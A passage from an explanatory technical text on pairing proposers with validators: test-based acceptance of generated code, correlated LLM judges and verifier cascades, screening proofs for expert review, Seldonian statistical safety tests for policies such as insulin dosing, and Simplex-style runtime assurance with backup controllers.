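The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For some of the weaker models, precision was lower than the share of tasks GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, solved on its first try. Those models could not match GPT-4o's first-try accuracy however many times they retried with the original tests.

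Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many tries a system should make if computing is free but wrong answers are penalized. They gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. The best number of tries was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, meaning the model wasn't worth using.

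A sixth try can do harm even when the first was worth making. The chance of solving a given task is the same on every try, but the easy tasks usually drop out early, so later tries go mostly to hard ones. In a simplified model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, 58 percent of tasks are easy, and Llama gets them right 87 percent of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

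On those figures, 84 percent of the programs accepted on the first try are correct. A third of the tasks need a second try, and five-sixths of these are hard, so only 58 percent of the programs accepted on the second try are correct. On the third try, the figure is 42 percent. Under the earlier cost rule, if an error loses as much as a success gains, an acceptance has to be at least 50 percent likely to be correct, so the system should stop after two tries. If an error loses twice as much, the requirement is 67 percent and the system should stop after one. If an error loses more than about five times as much, even the first try isn't worth making.

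For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with more tries, so the best number of tries was much higher than for other models when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Much of the gap between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests, which suggests that better tests would have narrowed it. The models are old, and newer ones will give different numbers, but a ceiling remains wherever the tests accept some wrong programs.

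### Dividing a budget between searching and checking

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined the question with more data, reanalysing public results from 26 models and several kinds of validator. The study distinguishes *coverage*, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, from the chance that the system picks a correct one. On 128 competition problems from the MATH collection, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98 percent with enough samples, but choosing the most common answer gives the correct one on only about 43 percent of the problems. On more than half of the problems, then, the model produced the right answer at least once but its most common answer was wrong.

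Coverage also rises more slowly than a simple calculation suggests. The model solves a MATH problem 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96 percent of them. Ten tries actually solve 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Iyengar also replicated the link between a model's ability and its false acceptances. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. The earlier study, by Stroebl and colleagues, had found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Both results can hold because Iyengar measured *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on *p*. If, for example, the weak model is right 10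 percent of the time and the strong one 85 percent, and the tests accept every correct program, Iyengar's values of *f* give a precision of 88 percent for the weak model and 95 percent for the strong one. The strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

If a validator gives a score, the designer can correct for this by setting a separate cut-off for each proposer. Iyengar compared two Llama models on math problems using 19 learned scorers. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of the 19 scorers passed more of the stronger model's wrong answers than the weaker model's. When Iyengar reset the cut-off for each model so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did so, about what chance would give. A fixed set of tests has no cut-off to adjust, so the designer has to write harder tests.

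Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a pilot on tasks with known answers to estimate *p*, *t* and *f* and how much they vary between tasks. It then chooses how many candidates to draw, from which models, and how strictly to check them. In every setting tested, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model", fell at least 2.5 points short of that choice in at least one setting. However, the pilot has to resemble the real workload. When Iyengar used only the oldest systems for a small pilot, the forecasts for newer ones were far too low.

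In one test, software agents tried to fix reported bugs and a language model validated the fixes. When the agent had a single attempt, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. Iyengar counts submitting nothing as a failure, like a wrong fix, so with one attempt a validator can lower the score but not raise it. SPLIT used no validator for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more, which fits the earlier example where the strict setting needed several attempts to do better. If a wrong fix could bring down a company's website, a validator might well be worth using even for a single attempt.

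### Why adding validators helps less than expected

Adding a second validator usually reduces false acceptances by less than the two validators' separate error rates suggest. Suppose a candidate must pass two validators that each accept 5 percent of bad candidates. If their errors are independent, 0.25 percent of bad candidates pass both. But the bad candidates that pass the first validator tend to be the convincing ones, so they are more likely than other bad candidates to pass the second.

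*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates the effect when a candidate must pass several checks in a row. In the main example, half of the candidates are good and always pass. On its own, each check would accept 30 percent of bad candidates. Some bad candidates are more convincing than others, which gives any two checks a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always agree. The first check then accepts 30 percent of the bad candidates, the second accepts 51 percent of those left, and the third accepts 62 percent of those that pass the second.

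| Number of checks | Precision if errors were independent | Precision with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

After five checks, 4.7 percent of the accepted candidates are bad, about twenty times the share expected if the checks were independent. Extra checks still help in this example. But if a tenth of the bad candidates can pass every check, precision never rises above 91 percent, however many checks are added.

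More checks can also lower precision if they sometimes reject good candidates. In another of Han's examples, each check accepts 67 percent of good candidates and 30 percent of bad ones on average. Precision peaks at 79 percent after five checks, when only 18 percent of the good candidates are left, and falls to 62 percent after twenty. Almost every good candidate risks rejection at each check, while a few bad ones nearly always pass, so a long series eventually removes good candidates faster than bad ones.

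A designer can estimate the correlation by running the validator twice on candidates known to be bad. A validator that accepts 30 percent of them on a single run would accept 9 percent on both runs if the runs were independent. If it accepts 15.3 percent on both, the correlation is (0.153 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.3. The bad candidates should come from the proposer that the system will use, because a validator may be good at catching other proposers' mistakes and poor at catching this one's. Checking whether some bad candidates *always* pass takes many more than two runs. Han tested the method only on simulated data, so the examples illustrate the possible effects of correlation but don't measure how much of it real validators have.

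Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for language models. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

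9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was correct 72.0 percent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, and on two similar tasks the best judge was more accurate than the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

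The questions may explain some of this. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and the judges may share an "error" where the human majority is debatable. But question difficulty explained only 7 to 14 percent of the gap on the main task, and the panel was again worth about two votes when the judges had to pick the better of two answers.

Iyengar gives an exact condition for when a vote among more judges lowers precision. With *p* fixed, precision depends only on the ratio *f*/*t*, so it falls if voting multiplies *f* by more than it multiplies *t*. Suppose 40 percent of candidates are good, and every judge accepts the same 90 percent of them. Of the bad candidates, 60 percent are persuasive, and each judge accepts one of these with a probability of 75 percent. The rest are weak, and the probability is only 5 percent. A single judge then accepts 47 percent of bad candidates,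 for a precision of 56 percent. The majority of a very large panel accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the weak ones. This raises *f* to 60 percent and leaves *t* at 90 percent, so precision falls to 50 percent.

Iyengar found a mild case of this with real judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Going from one judge's verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent and of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent, so *f* grew by the larger factor. Overall success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 percentage points, so the extra verdicts wasted money but did little harm. The condition did not hold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by as much as 4.8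 points. A designer can't tell which case applies without testing the judges on the task itself.

Han recommends spending money on validators that differ from the proposer and from each other before adding more of the same. They could, for example, use another model family, other evidence or a software tool. Kohli's results suggest that another model family may not be enough, since the nine judges already came from seven companies. A program that runs the code, or a reviewer who can see records the proposer never saw, seems more likely to make different mistakes.

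### Screening candidates for experts

In some systems the validator only screens candidates, and a human expert studies the ones that pass. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers this arrangement for research mathematics, where a model can write far more proofs than experts can read and very few of those proofs are right.

A conservative validator would be the wrong choice here. The expert will catch a false acceptance after some extra reading, but nobody looks again at a correct proof that the validator has rejected. If a discovery is worth 1,000 times as much as the time needed to read one proof, the cost rule implies that the expert should read any proof with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being right. Nie and colleagues therefore cap false rejections, for example at 5 percent of valid solutions, and reject as many invalid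 solutions as they can within that limit. They call this *one-sided verification*.

Their measure of expert effort is the number of candidates an expert reads for each valid one that gets through, which is

1 + *f*(1 − *p*)/(*tp*),

or simply 1 divided by the precision. If 1 proof in 100 is right, an expert with no validator reads 100 proofs for each valid one. The lenient setting from earlier reduces this to 6.5 and the strict setting to 1.8. But the strict setting also throws away 40 percent of the valid proofs, and even the lenient one loses 10 percent, so neither would meet a 5 percent cap.

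The usual way to adjust a language model's strictness is to ask it for many verdicts on a solution and reject the solution if enough are negative. Nie and colleagues found that the benefit of adding verdicts levels off. More verdicts give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a given solution, but they can't help if the model tends to misjudge that solution.

The paper's own tool, OSVerify (described earlier), gives the model the easier task of judging suggested errors instead of whole solutions. One agent looks for errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. A second agent decides whether each suggested error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and a single serious error leads to rejection. On one set of research problems, the same model scored 0.90 at judging a suggested error and 0.68 at judging a whole solution,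 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5 percent of valid ones. Every method used the same fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to simulate cases where the problem is too hard for the validator to solve itself.

| Method | Putnam100 (competition problems) | FirstProof-Eval (research problems) |
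|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Vote over repeated verdicts | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training for the second agent | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict rejected too many valid solutions, so the only way to stay under the cap was to pass everything. OSVerify with this model left experts with 46 percent fewer invalid solutions to read than voting did, averaged over these two benchmarks and a third, Hard2Verify. The extra training raised this average reduction to 57 percent, but on Hard2Verify it slightly lowered the share of invalid solutions rejected, from 84.7 to 83.2 percent.

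The benchmarks are also small. According to Liu, Putnam100 contains 50 valid solutions and FirstProof-Eval only 35. A 5 percent cap on false rejections allows only one in FirstProof-Eval, so a different verdict on a single proof could force the designer to move the cut-off.

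## Statistical safety tests on limited data

Sometimes the candidate is a *policy*, a rule that will make thousands of decisions, such as a formula for setting insulin doses or ranking university applicants. Almost any policy does harm in some cases, so its safety depends on how often it does. The validator can only estimate that rate from past cases, and when there are few of them, a harmful policy can look safe by luck.

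### The Seldonian algorithm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, set out a general method for this problem. They call a learning algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it keeps the chance of returning an unacceptable policy below a limit that the user sets. A simple version works as follows:

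1. Split the available data into *candidate data* and *safety data*.
2. Search the candidate data for the best-performing policy that seems likely to pass the test in step 3. This is *candidate selection*.
3. Use the safety data to calculate an upper bound on that policy's harm, set high enough that it falls below the true figure at most, say, 5 percent of the time. This is the *safety test*.
4. If the bound is within the allowed harm, return the policy. If not, return "No Solution Found".

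Candidate selection is the proposer and the safety test is the validator. If the result is No Solution Found, the system uses the fallback, usually the policy already in use. The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test, so candidate selection can use any method as long as it never uses the safety data.

Thomas and colleagues count No Solution Found as an acceptable result, which makes sense when the existing policy is acceptable too. But if a university's current admissions rule discriminates against women, No Solution Found leaves the discrimination in place. Thomas and colleagues also concede that the method may not be usable when there is no existing policy and somebody has to decide.

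### What the guarantee covers

Let *D* be the data, *a*(*D*) the policy that the algorithm returns, and *g* the amount by which a policy's harm exceeds the allowed level. The guarantee is

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

where *δ* is the chance of failure that the user will accept. The only random element is the data. If many hospitals each collected a fresh data set from the same population and ran the algorithm with *δ* = 0.05, at most about 5 percent of them would get a policy that is too harmful. The authors explain in UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page about the work, that an algorithm required to be certain could never act at all.

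The user sets the allowed harm separately from *δ*. A hospital might allow harm in 10 percent of cases and want 95 percent confidence that the policy stays within that limit. The guarantee covers only the average over all patients, so a policy can pass even if it often harms one small group. It also applies to each constraint separately. With five constraints, each tested at *δ* = 5 percent, the chance of breaking at least one could be as high as 25 percent.

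*δ* limits the false-acceptance rate, but the share of returned policies that are safe also depends on how often the search produces a safe candidate. So 95 percent confidence does not mean that 95 percent of the returned policies are safe.

### A worked test

Suppose each held-out case scores 1 if the policy would have caused harm and 0 if not. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a margin to add to the observed harm rate, which for *m* independent cases is

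margin = √(ln(1/*δ*) / (2*m*)).

With 1,000 cases and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the allowed harm is 10 percent, the policy passes only if the observed harm is at most 6.1 percent. With 100 cases the margin is 12.2 points, so even a policy with no observed harm fails. Such a policy needs at least 150 cases to pass.

Hoeffding's inequality is this strict because it works for any harm score with a known range, whatever its distribution. When harm is yes or no, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives the same guarantee with less data. Under that calculation, a policy would pass with up to 84 harms if tested on 1,000 cases, or up to 4 if tested on 100.

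Student's *t*-test instead estimates the margin from how much the scores vary. It needs much less data than Hoeffding's inequality, but it assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*. The approximation can fail badly when harm is rare and there are few cases. If ten cases contain no harm, the scores don't vary, so the *t*-test gives a margin of zero and the policy passes. A policy that harms 12 percent of people would pass this way 28 percent of the time, well above the test's intended limit of 5 percent.

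The test also has to allow for the number of candidates. If a designer tests 100 policies on the same 1,000 cases, each with a 5 percent chance of a false acceptance, at least one harmful policy could easily pass. The *Bonferroni correction* divides *δ* by the number of candidates, so each is tested at 0.05/100 = 0.0005. The margin rises to 6.2 points and the limit on observed harm falls to 3.8 percent. Because the margin depends on a logarithm, each additional candidate raises it by less, and 10,000 candidates would lower the limit only to 2.2 percent. But the designer has to fix the list before seeing test results, and candidates chosen in response to earlier verdicts require a different method.

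### Predicting the test without seeing its data

If candidate selection were based only on performance, it would often choose a policy that fails the safety test. So it predicts the test's result by applying the test's formula to the candidate data, using the number of cases in the safety data to set the margin. In the example with 1,000 safety cases, it would choose only among policies with at most 6.1 percent harm on the candidate data.

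This prediction tends to be too optimistic because a search over many policies tends to select those that happen to look safer than they are. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes this bias. To counter it, *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from Thomas's group at UMass, doubles the margin in the prediction, a step it calls "a hack". In the example, the search would then aim for at most 2.3 percent harm.

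Predicting from the safety data would be more accurate, but it would invalidate the guarantee. At worst, the search could find a policy that acts safely in exactly those 1,000 cases and unsafely everywhere else, and the test would detect no harm. A bad prediction from the candidate data can cause an unnecessary No Solution Found, but it doesn't raise the chance of a false acceptance above *δ*.

The designer must also decide how to divide the data. More candidate data helps the search find a better policy, but it leaves fewer cases for the test, so good policies fail more often. The table shows this for 1,250 total cases, an allowed harm rate of 10 percent and a policy with a true harm rate of 5 percent.

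| Cases for search | Cases for test | Highest observed harm that passes | Chance that the policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,000 | 6.1% | 95% |
| 500 | 750 | 5.5% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 2.3% | 1% |

Thomas and colleagues used 20 percent of the data for the search in their regression algorithms. The tutorial's code uses 40 percent. UMass' *Safety Test* calls this choice arbitrary and says the best split is still an open question.

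### The 2019 experiments

Thomas and colleagues used nine entrance-exam scores to predict the grades of 43,303 students in Brazil over their first three semesters at university. On average, three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap between the two average errors was 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. They then required a gap of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. Three quasi-Seldonian variants had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 and always returned a solution, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

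Ordinary regression with an added penalty for the gap worked only when the penalty had the right weight. A weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. A user would have to analyze the data further to choose the weight, whereas the Seldonian method lets the user state the acceptable gap directly.

This experiment provides little evidence about the 5 percent failure rate, because each run left out one student and trained on the other 43,302, so the data hardly changed between runs. Another experiment tested the rate more directly by drawing 250 samples of each of several sizes from the same records. Classifiers were trained to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, one at a time. The Seldonian classifiers violated the chosen definition in fewer than 5 percent of trials at every sample size, but with small samples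 they often returned No Solution Found. Two existing methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair results under at least one definition.

The insulin experiment used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Before each meal, a calculator recommends

dose = (blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrate/CR,

where CF and CR are settings for the individual patient. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the second term is 6 units if CR is 10 and 7.1 units if CR is 8.5. For the simulated patient, a CR of 10 was close to ideal, while 8.5 often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

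The experiment assumed that a doctor had given a range for each setting, and the simulation used a random pair of values from these ranges each day. The algorithm considered 27 candidates, each of which narrowed the ranges to a different region a quarter of the size. It could recommend a candidate only with 95 percent confidence that low blood sugar would be no more common than under the doctor's ranges. The algorithm used a Bonferroni correction for 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the existing policy. It didn't split the data because the candidates were fixed in advance.

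In 200 trials, the algorithm never recommended a change that made low blood sugar more common. It began recommending changes after about a month of data, did so frequently after 75 days, and always did so after about 180. A version without the safety test always recommended a change, and with little data the change was often harmful. That version needed about 75 days of data before its recommendations were safe at least 95 percent of the time, so the test added little delay. But the results come from a simulator and rely on a *t*-test, and Thomas and colleagues don't propose using the algorithm on patients in its current form.

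### Judging a new policy from old records

The insulin algorithm estimated each candidate's effect from days when the random settings fell in that candidate's region, without trying the candidate itself before recommending it. After 75 days, it had about 19 such days per candidate.

If a new policy takes the same actions as the old one but in different proportions, *importance sampling* reweights the old records to match. Suppose the old policy gives 20 percent of patients a high dose, chosen at random, and the new one would give it to 60 percent. Each high-dose record then counts three times, and each low-dose record counts half. Suppose 1,000 records contain 20 harms among the 200 high-dose patients and 16 among the other 800. The estimated harm rate for the new policy is

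(3 × 20 + 0.5 × 16) / 1,000 = 6.8 percent,

compared with 3.6 percent for the old one.

Since one harm can now count as 3, Hoeffding's margin triples to 11.6 points, and getting it back to 3.9 would take 9,000 records. When a policy makes a series of decisions for each patient, the weights multiply, so ten decisions, each with a weight of 3, give a combined weight of 59,049. The method also fails if the old policy never used the high dose, or if doctors gave it to sicker patients for reasons the records don't show.

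Before 2019, Thomas and other co-authors had used logged data for *high-confidence policy improvement*. Their algorithms returned a new policy only if it was very likely to perform at least as well as a baseline set by the user. These were early Seldonian algorithms, and the only harm they guarded against was a drop in performance. The versions with strict guarantees often needed a lot of data, while the *t*-test versions needed far less.

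*Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that makes better use of the log for an agent working with unfamiliar partners, such as a warehouse robot among robots it doesn't control. The algorithm uses part of the log to identify which of several known types each partner belongs to, and to model how the environment responds. The model predicts the results of a new policy, and importance sampling corrects the prediction using the rest of the log. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The algorithm tests a fixed list of candidates and divides *δ* by their number.

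The experiments used three simulated games. In the simplest, three players advance by choosing the same action, and the constraint was a minimum level of agreement. An agent that skipped the safety test chose an unreliable policy 10 to 25 percent of the time, while the full algorithm never did, even with 20 logged episodes. In a two-player blackjack game, the algorithm needed about 5,000 episodes before it began to return policies regularly. With very little data in that game, the *t*-test version occasionally accepted a bad policy, but a version with a stricter bound did not. In a larger foraging game, the *t*-test version found a policy about 75 percent of the time with 10,000 episodes.

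The guarantee assumes that partners keep behaving as they did in the log, whatever the agent does. That may be reasonable for robots with fixed programs, but people are likely to adapt to a robot that starts driving faster.

Prinster and colleagues offer an alternative to accepting or rejecting a whole policy. They start with a safe policy and an optimized one, and limit how much more often the deployed policy can take an action than the safe policy would. Data from the safe policy determine how loose this limit can be. A tight limit keeps the deployed policy close to the safe one, so the method can often make a small improvement where a Seldonian test would return No Solution Found.

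In exchange, it controls only the expected harm. Suppose a procedure produces a policy with 4 percent harm nine times out of ten and one with 40 percent harm the rest of the time. The average is 7.6 percent, which is within a 10 percent limit, but the procedure breaks the limit one time in ten, more often than a Seldonian test with *δ* = 0.05 would allow.

### Three premises

All these guarantees depend on the test data resembling the cases in which the policy will be used. Suppose a policy harms 4 percent of patients without kidney disease and 30 percent of patients with it, who make up 5 percent of the test data. Its overall harm rate is 5.3 percent, and it will probably pass the 1,000-case test. If a hospital then uses it in a ward where 30 percent of patients have kidney disease, the harm rate will be 11.8 percent, even though the test was correct for the population it sampled.

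The validator must also be able to measure the harm. Grades exist only for students who enrolled, so a test on grades can't show how well a rejected applicant would have done. If a hospital records only four in five harms, a policy that appears to meet a 10 percent limit may harm 12.5 percent of patients. Thomas and colleagues also exclude harms that the user never thought of.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases are 20 meals each from 50 patients. A patient who reacts badly to one dose will probably react badly to others, so these cases contain less information than 1,000 independent ones would. A safe approach is to treat each patient's average as one case, but 50 cases give a margin of 17.3 points, so no policy could pass. One meal from each of 1,000 patients would be much more useful for this purpose.

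### When conditions change

A hospital can respond to changing conditions by retesting the policy regularly on recent cases. If it tests every month and wants at most a 5 percent chance of error over the whole year, it can allow each test an error probability of 0.05/12. With 1,000 new cases a month, this lowers the limit on observed harm from 6.1 to 4.8 percent. With 250, the margin is 10.5 percentage points, so no policy can pass. The hospital could narrow the margin by adding older cases, but those are the most likely to be out of date.

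If the hospital knows how its mix of patients will change, it can reweight the old cases. In the kidney example, each patient with kidney disease would count six times, because their share rises from 5 to 30 percent. The margin would grow sixfold, to 23 points, and the hospital would need 36,000 cases to bring it back to 3.9 points. Reweighting also assumes that the harm rate within each group stays the same.

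The hospital could instead require the policy to meet the 10 percent limit in each group separately. This would protect against any change in the mix of groups, but the hospital would have to collect many more cases from small groups and would reject policies that are safe for most patients. The example policy would fail because of its effect on patients with kidney disease, even if the hospital could use it safely for everyone else.

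When conditions change gradually, a designer can try to predict a policy's future performance. According to Zorzi and colleagues, Chandak and co-authors extended the Seldonian method to changing environments in 2020, again using a candidate search and a safety test. Any such method must make assumptions about how conditions change, because past data can't rule out a sudden change.

Monitoring the policy after deployment requires fewer assumptions about the future. The hospital can return to the old policy if recorded harm rises too far, but by then some patients will already have suffered harm.

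## Checking actions in real time with a backup controller

A safety test limits how often a policy does harm, but it can't stop a particular harmful action. In cars, aircraft and medical pumps, engineers can add a check on every action just before it takes effect. The proposer is a controller, meaning a program or person that repeatedly observes the machine and issues commands. The validator may have only a few milliseconds to decide whether to accept a command. If it rejects one, a simpler *backup controller* has to take over a machine that is already moving. Engineers call this arrangement *runtime assurance*.

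### Checking whether the system can recover

The wrapper in the sorting example could confirm that a list was in order, but a command to a machine seldom has one right answer. A driver might sensibly brake now or half a second later. Sha therefore proposes checking whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. The validator rejects the command if the backup controller might fail to do so, and otherwise accepts it, even if another command would have been better.

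One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgment, and too much morphine can kill, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. It can do this without measuring the patient's pain, by refusing any dose that would make the total dangerous.

A *recoverable state* is one from which the backup controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. A system can be within those limits now without being in a recoverable state. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car moving toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't crashed yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

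The guarantee comes from an argument by induction:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Before each action, the validator predicts what the action would do. It accepts the action only if the system stays within its limits throughout the step and ends in a recoverable state.
3. If the validator rejects the action, the backup controller acts instead. The current state is recoverable, so the backup keeps the system safe and leaves it in another recoverable state.

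Every step therefore begins in a recoverable state, and the system never reaches a point where harm is unavoidable. This holds for any proposer, as long as the backup works, the sensors report the state correctly and the validator can predict what each action will do.

### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the validator runs every half second. The proposer wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the next half second. In that time the car would travel

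20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

and reach 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed would take another 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 m, so the car needs 54.4 m in total. If the obstacle is 60 m away, the validator accepts the acceleration. If it is 50 m away, the backup controller brakes immediately and stops the car in 40 m.

On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 m/s². Stopping from 21 m/s would then take 55.1 m, for a total of 65.4 m. Suppose the obstacle is 60 m away and the road is wet. A validator that assumes 5 m/s² accepts the acceleration, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6.6 m/s (24 km/h), even if it brakes as hard as it can after the half second. A validator that assumes 4 m/s² rejects the acceleration, and the car stops after 50 m.

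On a dry road, the pessimistic validator also rejects the acceleration whenever the gap is between 54.4 and 65.4 m, although the car could accelerate safely. It gives up 11 m of usable road in case the surface is wet. It also makes the car slower, since the highest speed from which the car can stop in a given distance is about 11 percent lower when braking at 4 m/s² than at 5 m/s².

Some false rejections come from the backup controller's limits rather than from pessimistic assumptions about the road. A backup that can only brake can't steer around an obstacle, as a good driver might, so the validator has to reject actions from which a better backup could have recovered.

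### Simplex: switching to a verified backup

Sha and others developed the *Simplex architecture* for control systems. At each step, the validator predicts the next state and checks whether it is recoverable. If it is not, the validator switches from the complicated controller to the backup without correcting the rejected command. Engineers have to verify the backup, the validator and the switch, but not the complicated controller.

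A formula gives the recoverable states for the car, but for most machines they are hard to calculate. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Engineers can calculate a recoverable region in advance, which makes the check very fast. With many variables, though, the calculation can become impossible or produce a region much smaller than the true one, so that the validator rejects many safe actions. Alternatively, the validator can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state and see whether it reaches safety. This avoids calculating the whole region, but it takes more computing during operation, and prediction errors can grow as the simulation runs further ahead.

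The region in which the main controller is allowed to act can be nearly as large as safety permits. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives a quick switching test from a mathematical proof that the backup is safe. In simulations of a microgrid, a small power grid with its own energy sources, the test switched control from a neural network to the backup only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. The microgrid stayed within its safety limits even when an attacker tampered with the neural network's inputs.

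Simplex remains a standard way to use controllers that nobody can verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) relies on it for controllers that include neural networks, and notes that the backup does not have to do everything the main controller does. For example, a delivery robot's backup can be safe even if it cannot make deliveries.

### Giving control back

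In early versions of Simplex, a controller that had proposed an unrecoverable action stayed switched off until a person turned it back on. This is safe, but one bad command can end the mission. If control instead returns as soon as the danger has passed, the system can switch back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the car from the example is 50 m from the obstacle and the proposer keeps proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s². The backup brakes hard for a second and a half, by which time the car has slowed enough for the validator to accept the acceleration. Half a second later the validator rejects it, and the car brakes again. The passengers would be safe but very uncomfortable, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that such switching also wears out equipment.

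The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for keeping it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, tested this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returned control to the neural network only once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. In other experiments, Phan and colleagues simulated the neural network's next several steps and returned control only if none of them would trigger another switch.

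The backup controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for about 16 seconds on average in those runs. That is long for this task, since the neural network's own runs averaged about 14 seconds. The backup had to stop the rover, choose a random safe direction and drive that way until the area was clear.

While the backup drove, the system kept training the neural network, penalizing it for each unrecoverable action it would have taken. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points. Before this extra training, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. Afterwards, it proposed one in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement might have been smaller on a new course.

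### Stored backup plans

Requiring a verified backup controller rules out some of the best methods for getting out of danger, such as neural networks and programs that solve an optimization problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking each backup plan instead of the program that produces it.

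When the main controller proposes a command, the backup controller writes a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere safe. In the car, the plan might be "accelerate for half a second, then brake until stopped". The validator simulates the whole plan. If the car stays within its limits throughout the plan and can remain safe indefinitely after it ends, the validator stores the plan and the car carries out the first command. If the next plan fails the check, arrives late or never arrives, the car continues with the stored plan and brakes.

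The plan certifies that its first command is recoverable. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller does, as long as its initial plan is safe and the validator never accepts an unsafe one. They also prove that a perfect backup and a complete validator would never override a main controller whose commands are all recoverable.

In one test, 12 simulated robots started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The validator rejected ten plans, and the robots followed stored plans until it accepted a new one. All 12 arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7.

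In another test, simulated F-16s flew toward each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones, which had mostly been analyzed with two aircraft at a time. Mehmood and colleagues compared using these networks directly with using them to write plans for the validator, which required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
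|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

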